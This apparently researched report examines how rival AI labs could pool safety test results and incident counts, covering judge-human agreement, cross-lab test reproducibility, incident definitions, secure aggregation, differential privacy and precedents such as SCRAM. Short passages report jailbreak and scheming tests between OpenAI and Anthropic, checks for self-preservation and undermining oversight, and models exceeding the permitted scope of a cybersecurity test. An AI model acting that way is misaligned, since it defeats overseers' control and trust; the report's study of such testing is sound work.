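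A high rate of agreement with humans can hide the problem. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a judge that labels every run safe agrees with the humans 99% of the time. Statisticians therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so this judge would score 0. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, GPT-4o reached an average kappa of 0.64 against bilingual human annotators on a sample of 3,000 responses. Many of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

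### The same test in two laboratories

In a later round, Singapore and South Korea improved agreement between their judge and human reviewers by asking the judge narrower questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, made as factual as possible. For example, the judge was asked whether any email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether any email disclosed sensitive information. In a 10% sample of runs, the judge and the human reviewers agreed on 99.3% of criteria for Singapore's runs and 95.6% for Korea's. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 figures, which counted whole tasks. Counted by whole runs, agreement in Singapore's sample was 91.7%, still higher than for either judge in the agentic exercise.

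The two institutes also tested whether they would get the same results. They shared twelve office and customer-service scenarios, three agent models, the criteria and the judge, but each built its own software to run the test. The table shows how many runs were fully correct and fully safe.

| Agent and scenarios | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's six scenarios | 10 of 60 (16.7%) | 9 of 60 (15.0%) |
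| Model B, Singapore's six scenarios | 35 of 60 (58.3%) | 21 of 60 (35.0%) |
| Model C, Singapore's six scenarios | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Model A, Korea's six scenarios | 12 of 56 (21.4%) | 12 of 60 (20.0%) |
| Model B, Korea's six scenarios | 20 of 55 (36.4%) | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |
| Model C, Korea's six scenarios | 10 of 52 (19.2%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five percentage points. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. Almost all of that gap comes from how well the agent did its job, since Model B was fully safe in all 60 runs in Singapore and 59 of 60 in Korea. If the pool had counted only safety failures, the two institutes' results for this model would have agreed closely. For the other models, the share of fully safe runs differed by up to 7.5 points.

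In the last row, Model C succeeded 11 times in Korea and 10 times in Singapore, but its success rate is higher in Singapore. This is because eight of the Singapore runs hit a limit before finishing and were left out of the denominator, while none of Korea's runs were excluded. If the two were members of a pool and had sent in only percentages, nobody could have found this out.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

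In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own in-house safety tests on models the other had released. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put a system's built-in instructions above a user's, whether they resisted jailbreaks, how often they made up facts, and whether they schemed (pursued hidden aims by deception). It published the results alongside those of four of its own models.

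Anthropic tested for cooperation with human misuse and for behavior in more unusual situations, such as whistleblowing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* also lists sycophancy, self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight among the problems the companies looked for.

Both companies switched off some safeguards outside their models that would have interfered with the tests. But OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the companies differ in their access to the models and each knows its own better. Its account gives several reasons to take the warning seriously.

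In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that human attackers developed against particular OpenAI models. Those attacks may miss weaknesses that only Claude has, so a good score is weaker evidence of robustness for Claude than for those OpenAI models. OpenAI also left out tests that use developer messages, a type of instruction that OpenAI and Anthropic structure differently.

The jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. An automated grader scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from the grader. The grader tended to fail answers that politely declined and offered something harmless instead of flatly refusing, and Claude gave more of these answers. Pooling the automated scores would have counted this difference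 in how the models decline as a difference in safety.

The main figure from that test, the average score on the most harmful 10% of jailbreak attempts, would also be hard to pool. If one member's attacks worked much better than another's, most of the most harmful 10% overall could come from that member, so averaging the two members' figures would give the wrong answer. Members would have to share the scores for individual attempts, or at least counts of how many fell into each score range.

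In the tests for made-up facts, the error rate depends on whether wrong answers are divided by all the questions or only by those the model answered. Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Suppose a model declines 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong. Its error rate is 15% if all the questions count and 50% if only the answered ones do, and a lab could defend either figure.

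OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought more standard software would make future rounds even easier. Three months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described the company's work with outside testers and government institutes but mentioned no second exchange with Anthropic.

### What counts as an incident?

The members at least know what they set out to measure with a test, but before they can add up incidents they must decide which events to count, and the main public schemes differ on this.

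The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in 2025. Its 29 criteria cover the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on press coverage, group the reports on one event under a single entry. Coders can then classify the event under several taxonomies, such as type of harm or technical cause. The OECD calls an event an "incident" only if it led to harm, and a "hazard" if it could plausibly have done so. The AI Incident Database also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Two honest members with identical records would therefore report different totals if they followed different schemes.

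The number of incidents in a pool can depend heavily on how the pool defines an incident. On August 3, 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from two labs had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another lab's models. A pool that counts broken safety rules would record 19 incidents. One that uses the OECD's definition would record only the events that caused harm, and one that groups events by cause might record a single incident for each lab.

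Ranking the two labs requires the number of runs as well as the counts. Even the number of runs is a rough measure for agents, because some runs offer many more opportunities to fail than others. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, the average number of steps per run ranged from 5 to 63, depending on the scenario and the software. For long tasks, hours of operation or number of actions may be a better denominator.

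Coders also have to agree on individual cases. In one of the Singapore–Korea runs, an agent had to summarize a list of software issues without revealing the secrets in them. It read only the titles and never opened the text that contained the secrets. The judge model rated this safe, but the human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had never faced the risk. The agreement rates from the joint exercises all come from test records like this one, in which coders can see everything the agent did. Coders who work from press reports see much less, so they probably agree less often.

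### When to publish a spread

If members ran the same system under the same rules, they should divide their total failures by their total runs. Averaging their percentages gives small samples too much weight. For example, if one member had 1 failure in 10 runs and another had 10 in 10,000, the average of their rates is about 5%, but their combined rate is 11 in 10,010, or about 0.11%.

Before publishing a combined figure, the operator should check whether the members' results differ by more than chance would explain. If every member has the same true failure rate *p* and makes *n* independent runs, the standard deviation of their reported rates is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a 5% failure rate and 1,000 runs each, that is about 0.7 percentage points, so roughly 95% of members should report between 3.6% and 6.4%. If one of six members reports 9%, it has probably tested a different system or scored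 it differently, and the operator should find out which before combining the results. Chance causes larger differences in small samples. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers is not clearly better.

When the members' systems differ, as they would in a pool of rival labs, an average may not describe any of them. If five labs' systems each have a failure rate of 1% and a sixth lab's has 25%, the unweighted average is 5%. A regulator who saw only that figure would worry too much about five labs and too little about the sixth. The range or the standard deviation would be more useful.

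Results may also need splitting by type of task. In the agentic exercise, a refusal counted as a pass on a malicious task but a failure on a harmless one, so the overall score of an agent that refused everything would depend only on the mix of tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend separate pass rates for each kind of scenario.

Some testers want disagreements published as well. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask AI companies to let outside evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff.

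A pool can calculate a standard deviation without seeing any member's rate. Each member submits its rate and the square of its rate, and the pool adds up the rates and the squares separately. For *k* members, the variance is the total of the squares divided by *k*, minus the square of the average rate. For the six labs in the example, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, a clear warning not to rely on the 5% average. The five labs with low rates can also infer from it that one of their rivals is doing much worse, which the sixth lab may have hoped to keep secret when it joined the pool.

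## How can rivals compute a total without showing their own figures?

Each member of a pool can disguise its figure with random numbers that cancel out when the operator adds up all the contributions, so the operator learns the total but none of the individual figures. Secret sharing, masking and homomorphic encryption all work roughly like this, but they differ in who could break the secrecy by colluding and what happens if somebody cheats. None of them hides what a recipient can work out from the total itself, which can be a lot in a pool of three labs.

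### Splitting a figure into shares

Suppose labs A, B and C had 4, 0 and 9 incidents last year and want to know the total. They agree to calculate modulo 100, which for positive numbers means keeping only the last two digits, so 113 becomes 13. Each lab splits its figure into three secret shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the last so that all three add up to its figure. Lab A picks 37 and 81, which add up to 118, which becomes 18. Its last share must then be 86, because 18 + 86 = 104, which becomes 4.

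Each lab gives one share to each of three share-holders, which can be independent organizations or the labs themselves. Each share-holder adds up the shares it receives and publishes the sum.

| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 37 | 81 | 86 | 4 |
| Lab B | 12 | 55 | 33 | 0 |
| Lab C | 70 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Published sum | 19 | 61 | 33 | 13 |

The published sums add up to 113, or 13, which is the correct total.

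Nobody can learn anything about a figure from only two of its three shares. Suppose holders 1 and 2 compare their shares from lab A, which are 37 and 81. These add to 18 modulo 100. If the missing share is 82, lab A had no incidents. If it is 86, lab A had 4, and if it is 91, lab A had 9. Exactly one missing share fits each possible figure, and lab A was equally likely to produce the pair 37 and 81 whatever its figure was. A faster computer doesn't help, because there is no code to break. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

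The three holders could reconstruct every figure by combining their shares, so a lab's figure stays private only if at least one holder keeps its shares secret. When the labs are the holders, each can ensure this by keeping one share of its own figure secret. The modulus must also be larger than any possible total, since otherwise a true total of 113 could look the same as 13.

The holders must calculate honestly too. A holder that publishes last can see that the other two sums come to 80 and publish 20 instead of 33 to make the total 0. The holders can prevent this by committing to their sums before anyone reveals one, although a holder could still commit to a wrong number. If one holder loses its shares or drops out, nobody can compute the total.

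### Masks that cancel out

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) replaces the share-holders with a single operator. Its protocol is designed for mobile phones, which often lose their connection partway through the computation.

In their protocol, every pair of members agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it. Suppose that A and B agree on 58, A and C on 23, and B and C on 91. Still working modulo 100, the labs send the operator these numbers:

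- Lab A sends 4 + 58 + 23 = 85.
- Lab B sends 0 − 58 + 91 = 33.
- Lab C sends 9 − 23 − 91 = −105, which becomes 95 after adding 200.

The operator adds 85, 33 and 95 to get 213, which reduces to 13 in modular arithmetic. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so only the total remains.

The labs can agree on masks without meeting by using Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each lab publishes one key and keeps another private. When A combines its private key with B's public key, it gets the same secret number that B gets by combining its private key with A's public key. The operator can pass the public keys along without being able to calculate that number. Each pair then uses the number as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into as many masks as the pair needs. Each pair needs only one agreement, even if the pool adds up a thousand different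 counts.

### What if a member drops out?

If lab C's connection fails after A and B have sent their numbers, the operator gets 85 + 33 = 118, which is 18 modulo 100. The correct total for A and B is 4. The extra 14 comes from the masks they shared with C, which add up to 23 + 91 = 114, or 14 modulo 100.

A and B could tell the operator those two masks, but this would expose C's figure if C had only been slow. When C's 95 arrived, the operator could add the masks back, get 95 + 23 + 91 = 209, and read C's figure, 9. A dishonest operator could do this deliberately by claiming that C had dropped out.

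Bonawitz and colleagues solve this by giving each member a personal mask as well. The full protocol has five steps:

1. Each member creates its keys, and the operator passes the public ones to the other members.
2. Each member picks a random seed for its personal mask. It splits this seed and its private masking key into shares, and sends every other member an encrypted share of each.
3. Each member adds its pairwise masks and its personal mask to its figure and sends the result to the operator.
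4. The operator announces whose results have arrived. The members sign this list and check one another's signatures.
5. For each member on the list, the others send the operator their shares of its personal seed. For each missing member, they send their shares of its masking key instead. The operator reconstructs these secrets, removes the remaining masks and reads the total.

An honest member never hands over both kinds of share for the same member. If the others treat C as missing, the operator can remove C's pairwise masks but not its personal one, so it cannot read C's figure even if C's message arrives late. The signatures in step 4 stop the operator from collecting both kinds of share by telling some members that C is present and others that it is missing.

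The shares in this protocol also differ from those in the earlier example, because the operator has to reconstruct a secret even if some members have dropped out. The protocol uses Shamir's secret sharing, in which any group with at least a chosen number of members, called the threshold, can recover the secret. With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, but one point isn't enough to narrow down the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to determine.

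A higher threshold protects against more colluding members but tolerates fewer dropouts. If the operator is dishonest, the proof of secrecy requires twice the threshold to be greater than the number of members plus the number who collude with the operator. A pool of six with a threshold of four can therefore tolerate two dropouts but only one colluder. Raising the threshold to five lets it tolerate three colluders but only one dropout.

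A pool of labs could probably accept a high threshold. *FederBoost* (2020), a system for training models on several organizations' data, assumes that its participants are large organizations that won't drop out midway, so it uses a much simpler protocol. Six labs could also wait until everyone is online.

Computing power should not be an obstacle for the labs either, since a pool of them might add up only a few hundred numbers. In a test by Bonawitz and colleagues, 500 members each contributed 100,000 numbers, and the calculation took each member less than a second. The operator needed about two seconds if everyone stayed and about a minute if 10% dropped out, not counting the time to send messages.

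The more serious technical worry is the key agreement. Unlike additive shares, masks are secure only if nobody can calculate the seeds from the public keys. The 2017 prototype used elliptic-curve cryptography with a standard curve called P-256. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) identifies these systems as elliptic-curve cryptography. The NSA advises turning on post-quantum settings, which are designed to resist quantum computers, or else using the strongest approved older methods.

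A new pool can follow that advice by replacing the key agreement and keeping the rest of the protocol. An existing pool has a harder problem, because anyone who recorded its messages might later be able to remove the masks. Additive sharing doesn't entirely avoid this problem. The shares themselves can't be cracked, but labs would normally send them over encrypted connections, and anyone who recorded and decrypted all three shares of a figure could add them up to recover it.

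### Adding encrypted figures

Homomorphic encryption lets an operator calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Labs A, B and C would encrypt their figures of 4, 0 and 9. The operator, who never holds the decryption key, would combine the three encrypted numbers into one that decrypts to 13.

In the simplest version, all the members share one key. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) points out that this fails if one member colludes with the operator, because the operator has everyone's encrypted figures and the member has the key to decrypt them. The paper treats a shared key as reasonable for hospitals that know each other and have signed agreements. Rival labs have more reason to worry, since a dishonest operator would need only one partner among them.

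In a safer version, each member holds part of the key, so all of them must take part to decrypt the total. A member's figure then stays secret even if the operator colludes with some other members, or in the strongest case with all of them. The colluders learn only what they can work out from the total. But encrypted numbers contain a little random noise, and an attacker who sees enough of the decryption can sometimes measure the noise and recover the key. The usual defense is to add much more noise during decryption, which can double the data members send. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues avoid most of this increase with a protocol that can only compute averages, which is enough for many pools.

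Modern homomorphic encryption relies on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on two lattice-based encryption standards. Otto (2026) writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly and poses no practical risk today. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that the NSA and companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI still urge a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. Homomorphic encryption uses related problems but not the same standards, so its designers should recheck their safety margins. A pool has no reason yet to avoid it.

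### Who has to be trusted?

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy party. A *semi-honest* party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may also send false messages or stop when that benefits it. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) surveyed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that most assume semi-honest parties because protecting against malicious ones requires more resources.

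| Method | Who could expose a member's figure by colluding | What happens if somebody breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Additive secret sharing | All the share-holders together | One share-holder can falsify the total |
| Pairwise masking | The operator and enough members to exceed the limit set by the threshold | With signatures, honest members' figures stay secret, but the total can be wrong |
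| Homomorphic encryption, one shared key | The operator and any one member | The basic protocol has no protection |
| Homomorphic encryption, split key | The operator and all the other members | The proof by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues does not cover this |

The semi-honest assumption is more plausible for labs than it may sound. A lab that sends malformed messages leaves evidence, and a contract can penalize the lab for doing so. Trying to learn rivals' figures from the messages received leaves no evidence, so the pool mainly has to guard against that.

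Participants can follow the protocol and still submit false inputs, and Bonawitz and colleagues note that doubled values would be hard to detect. They considered adding cryptographic proofs that each input lies within a permitted range, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the whole protocol.

### Which statistics are cheap?

Sums and counts take little computation, as does anything that members can build from them. To get a mean, somebody divides a sum after the pool has published it, and a pooled failure rate is one sum divided by another. For a histogram, each member reports how many of its incidents fall into each range, and the pool adds up the counts for each range.

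Multiplying hidden figures is harder than adding them. A share-holder can add shares without talking to anyone, but suppose the pool has to multiply *a* and *b*, which members have split into *a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ and *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃. The product includes terms such as *a*₁ × *b*₂, and no single holder has both numbers, so the holders have to exchange extra disguised messages for every multiplication. Finding which of two hidden figures is larger takes many such multiplications.

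Medians therefore take a lot of computation, because finding the middle figure means comparing figures. They would be useful in a pool whose members might lie, since one absurd entry distorts a median much less than an average. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues say it remains unclear whether medians and similar robust statistics are compatible with existing secure aggregation protocols. A histogram is a substitute that takes less computation. If each of 300 hospitals puts a 1 in the range that contains its incident count and a 0 in all the others, the summed histogram shows which range contains the median, but it also reveals the rest of the distribution to everyone.

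A linear regression takes fairly little computation if each member has complete records, with both the outcome and the factors that might explain it. Each member multiplies and adds up its own columns in private, and the pool only has to sum the results. A logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a run failed, normally takes many rounds. The pool must either reveal an intermediate result after each round or do the whole calculation on hidden data. In tests of model training by Capano and colleagues, working entirely on hidden data could be a thousand times slower than ordinary computing. Letting members do most of the work on their own data was about ten times faster than the fully hidden method, but it revealed the intermediate results.

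Matching free text takes the most computation. Suppose six labs each hold 1,000 written reports of near misses and want to know which describe the same problem. Checking every report against every report from another lab takes 15 million comparisons, and each must test whether two differently worded passages mean the same thing. Finding identical strings is much easier, but it would miss a jailbreak with one word changed. It would be more practical for the labs to agree on a list of categories and each code their own reports, because they would then only need to add up counts.

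### What the total still reveals

The proofs behind all these methods show that colluding parties learn only their own figures and what the result implies. But if the total is 13, and labs A and B tell each other that they had 4 and 0 incidents, they can work out that C had 9. No cryptographic method can prevent this while also giving them the correct total.

Even without an accomplice, lab C learns that neither A nor B had more than 4 incidents. If the total had been 0, every lab would know every other lab's figure.

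A change in membership can also expose a figure to people outside the pool. Suppose C leaves and the pool recalculates last year's total without it. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract 4 from 13 to get C's figure, 9. If the pool publishes only new totals and doesn't recalculate old ones, as in the earlier example of a seventh member joining, the subtraction gives only an estimate.

Partial totals can also reveal a member's figure, even if no one leaves the pool. Suppose the pool publishes separate totals for three products, each made by a different pair of labs, and each lab's figure counts toward both of its products. The totals are 4 for A and B, 13 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. Adding the first two and subtracting the last gives twice A's figure, so A had (4 + 13 − 9)/2 = 4 incidents, and the other two figures follow. A pool that answers many overlapping questions will eventually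 reveal its members' data, even if each answer looks harmless on its own.

Designers of secure aggregation usually acknowledge this gap. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), a design for hospitals training a model on recordings of brain activity, does not claim to protect against inference from the finished model. A pool can reduce the risk by fixing its membership and questions in advance and refusing to publish totals over small groups, though these rules protect only against attacks that someone anticipated.

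### Adding noise to the result

Differential privacy is a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the published result, and let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ only in the contribution the pool wants to hide. *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

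The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) allows a tiny chance that it fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than e, or about 2.7, times as likely with the contribution as without it. Suppose someone thinks C is equally likely to have had no incidents or 9. After seeing the published result, that person can be at most 73% sure of either number, even if they know A's and B's figures.

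To meet this condition, the pool commonly adds Laplace noise to the total, which has the density

(1/2*b*) × e^(−|*x*|/*b*).

Errors become exponentially less likely as they get larger. The scale *b* is the largest change the hidden contribution could make to the total, divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 × *b*.

To hide a whole member, the pool must first limit how much any member can contribute. If no lab can report more than 10 incidents, removing a lab changes the total by at most 10. At ε = 1, *b* is therefore 10 and the standard deviation is about 14, more than the true total of 13. The labs would learn almost nothing from the published figure, which would be negative about 14% of the time and within 5 of the truth only about 39% of the time.

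The pool could instead hide only a single incident. Removing one incident changes the total by 1, so the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 1.4, and the published figure is within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time. But A and B could subtract their own figures and conclude that C had roughly 9 incidents. If they had to decide whether C had 0 or 9, they would be right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 68% if the noise hid the whole lab.

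Many published systems protect only individual records. Capano and colleagues found that 27% of the systems they surveyed protect everything one user contributes. Protecting individual records helps a hospital hide whether a particular patient's case is in the data, but it does little to help a lab hide how many incidents it had.

Raising ε reduces the noise but weakens the guarantee. Apple has used ε = 16 per user per day to learn new words from keyboards, according to a list of deployments kept by the blogger Ted. At that value, the noise for hiding a whole lab would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. But the formula would allow a result to be almost nine million times as likely with a lab's data as without it, and A and B would almost always guess right about C.

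Publishing totals repeatedly weakens privacy, because the values of ε add up under the simplest accounting method. Twelve monthly totals at ε = 1 each give a combined ε of 12. To keep the whole year at ε = 1 with the same limit of 10 incidents per month, the pool would need to add noise with a standard deviation of about 170 to each monthly total. More refined accounting can reduce the noise required, but not enough to make the totals useful for three labs.

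The labs also need to add the noise without learning its value. A trusted operator could add it for them, but they were trying to avoid relying on one. In *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for tuning models across several organizations, each of the *n* members adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with variance σ²/*n* before secure summation, so the total contains noise with variance σ².

In a small pool, colluding members can remove much of this protection by subtracting the noise they added. If A and B collude, they remove two-thirds of the variance, and only C's third still protects it. Capano and colleagues describe the main remedies as adding more noise or using more demanding cryptography. If each of the three labs added enough noise to protect itself alone, the standard deviation of the total would rise by a factor of √3, from 14 to about 24. The labs would get the same accuracy without cryptography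 if each published its own noisy figure.

### Why hundreds of hospitals are easier than three labs

The noise needed to hide one member depends on how much that member could contribute, so it stays the same as more members join and the total grows. The next table assumes that members average 4.3 incidents, as the three labs do, with a limit of 10 each and ε = 1.

| Members | Expected total | Standard deviation of the noise | Noise as a share of the total |
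|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 109% |
| 6 | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| 30 | 130 | 14 | 11% |
| 300 | 1,300 | 14 | 1.1% |

A pool of 300 hospitals can therefore hide each hospital's figure completely and still publish a total that is accurate to within a few percent. Collusion is also less of a threat, since 299 hospitals would have to combine their figures to work out the last one exactly. But if even a large pool publishes totals without noise for the same period before and after a hospital leaves, the difference between them reveals that hospital's figure.

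The advantage shrinks when the pool divides its total into categories. If the 300 hospitals' 1,300 incidents fall evenly into 50 categories, each category has about 26. The noise in each category still has a standard deviation of 14, so each category's count is as unreliable as the total for six labs. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* lists this effect of noise on small groups among the method's hazards.

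Training a model is a more extreme case, because the pool has to publish a number for each adjusted part of the model. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) tested this with 96 institutions and noise that hid each institution as a whole. A network with about 500,000 adjustable numbers did no better than chance. Adjusting only a small part of an already trained model, which involved about one ten-thousandth as many numbers, recovered most of the accuracy. Ninety-six members can therefore be plenty for computing a few totals even when they are far too few for training a large model.

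The limit on each member's contribution is another weak point. If a hospital has 40 incidents and the limit is 10, the pool will count only 10 of them. The limit therefore distorts the figures of the hospitals with the most incidents, which are the ones the pool most needs to know about. A higher limit requires more noise for everyone, and the pool has to choose the limit without looking at the data.

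Labs may find it even harder to hide their number of runs than their number of incidents. If six labs each have up to 50,000 runs and the pool wants to hide any one lab's run count at ε = 1, the noise added to the total would have a standard deviation of about 71,000, compared with a true total of at most 300,000. If the pool also had to hide the labs' failures, the resulting failure rate would be useless. If the labs were willing to publish their run counts, only the failure count would need noise.

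A small pool can also publish a less precise answer. The three labs could use a secure comparison to learn only whether their total was above 10. This takes more computation than a sum, but the amount is trivial for three figures. Since the answer is yes, A and B can still work out together that C had at least 7 incidents, but not that it had exactly 9. A and C, with 13 between them, learn nothing about B, because the answer would have been yes whatever B reported.

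A small group of labs that wants an accurate total has to accept that members may be able to work out each other's figures. The labs can limit who receives the total and forbid recipients by contract from using it to work out a lab's figures. Secure aggregation still hides the figures from the operator and from any member acting alone. But a lab that would be seriously harmed if its two rivals learned its incident count should not join a pool of three that publishes exact totals.

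## Where has secure aggregation been used, and did it work?

Companies, employers, government agencies and farmers have used secure aggregation and related methods on real data since 2008, and the calculations have mostly worked. Recruiting participants and settling legal questions usually took far longer than the computing. In small pools, the results revealed a lot about individual members. None of the projects in the table handled AI evaluation results or AI incidents. The closest precedent is SCRAM, which combined companies' records of cyberattacks.

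| Project | First use | Who contributed data | What they wanted to know | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRAM | 2020 | Six or seven large companies | Which security failures cost the most | Rounds with 83 municipalities and 25 firms |
| Boston pay-gap studies | 2015 | About 40 employers | How pay differs by gender and race | A new round every two years |
| Estonian student study | 2015 | An education ministry and a tax authority | Whether students with jobs fail to graduate on time | A study of students with special needs |
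| Danish sugar-beet auction | 2008 | 1,200 bidders | The price at which to trade growing contracts | Further auctions |
| COVID-19 exposure notifications | 2020–21 | Smartphone users | How well the warnings were working | Draft internet standards |

### SCRAM: pooling records of cyberattacks

Companies rarely share details of cyberattacks because they fear for their reputations and don't want competitors to learn how they protect themselves. MIT researchers built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to find out which security failures cost companies the most without having a trusted third party collect the data. Companies often refused such arrangements because the third party could itself be hacked, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*.

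De Castro, Lo and colleagues described the first round in *SCRAM* (2020). Each company listed its defenses, its losses from attacks over two years and the failures that led to each loss. It encrypted this information and sent it to a central server, which added up the encrypted entries. Every company then had to use its own key to unlock the result. According to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), people had to enter the data by hand on computers cut off from any network, and the prototype could only count and add.

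MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, took part and contributed data on 50 incidents. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the same project by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, counts only six firms. The missing firm may be one that, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity*, had formatted its data wrongly.

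Three kinds of failure had each cost the companies more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorized ports (network entry points that should be closed), and managing security logs badly. The second was a surprise, because every company said it had blocked unauthorized ports. Either the defenses were weaker than the companies believed or some companies had described them wrongly, and it's impossible to tell which from the totals. The finding was still useful, and a pool of AI labs might likewise discover that many of their incidents come from failures of a safeguard they all report having.

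The sample was too small for much else. The researchers wanted to put a dollar figure on the risk of each defense failing, but Reynolds thought this would take 70 or 80 companies. They also worried that one unusually large loss could be inferred from the totals. Recruiting more companies was difficult at first because many wanted to see the first results before contributing anything.

### SCRAM's later rounds

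The project continued and found a larger group among local governments. Baral, Reynolds and colleagues used data from 83 municipalities in *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*. Weitzner (2024), in the slides *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, puts the average municipality's chance of a significant incident at 1.6% a year and the average loss at about $158,000. At that rate, the 83 municipalities together would have only one or two such incidents a year.

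The slides also show how hard it is to check members' answers. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had an adoption score of 72 out of 100 based on the municipalities' answers and 24 in a separate insurance survey. Weitzner warns that the two surveys used different methods, so the gap doesn't prove that the municipalities exaggerated. But if they did, nobody could have detected it from their encrypted entries.

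For another round, Reynolds and colleagues recruited 25 large American firms from one information-sharing body. The firms rated themselves on 22 defenses and reported incidents that had cost them more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023. Three firms reported four incidents, with combined losses of $580,000. Four incidents among 25 firms over 2.5 years is a rate of 6.4% per firm per year, but with so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 16%.

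The researchers then used the results to build a formula that estimates a firm's risk from the quality of its defenses. It predicts that a firm with much weaker defenses than its peers faces more than five times the average annual loss. This estimate is shaky because the researchers fitted the formula to only three data points. For two of them, they had to guess how good the firm's defenses were, because the totals did not link losses to individual firms' defenses.

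The same totals were precise enough to expose some of the losses. The pool revealed that the losses summed to $580,000, and that two firms had losses between $50,000 and $500,000 and a third had losses between $5,000 and $50,000. If these ranges cover each firm's whole loss, the first two firms lost at least $530,000 together, so one of them lost at least $265,000. The other could estimate the largest loss much more closely by subtracting its own. If it had lost $100,000, it would know that the largest loss was between $430,000 and $475,000. The researchers, who had no loss of their own to subtract, estimated the largest loss at $450,000 for their model.

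In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis, Magrefty examined this problem more formally and showed that SCRAM's results reveal sensitive information about individual participants. Magrefty found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two alternatives. One replaces figures with yes-or-no answers and randomizes some of them. The other groups similar figures and publishes only a summary of each group.

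SCRAM kept inputs secret and led companies to contribute data they would otherwise have withheld. It did much less to limit what the results revealed.

### Boston: measuring pay gaps

In 2013, Boston's city government wanted to measure gender and racial pay gaps and gave the job to the Boston Women's Workforce Council. Employers promised to supply payroll figures, but the project stalled. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024), in *PETs in Practice*, found that the employers worried about legal and commercial risks. The organizations that might have held the data for them also feared lawsuits. Boston University, which already worked with the city, suggested secure computation as a solution.

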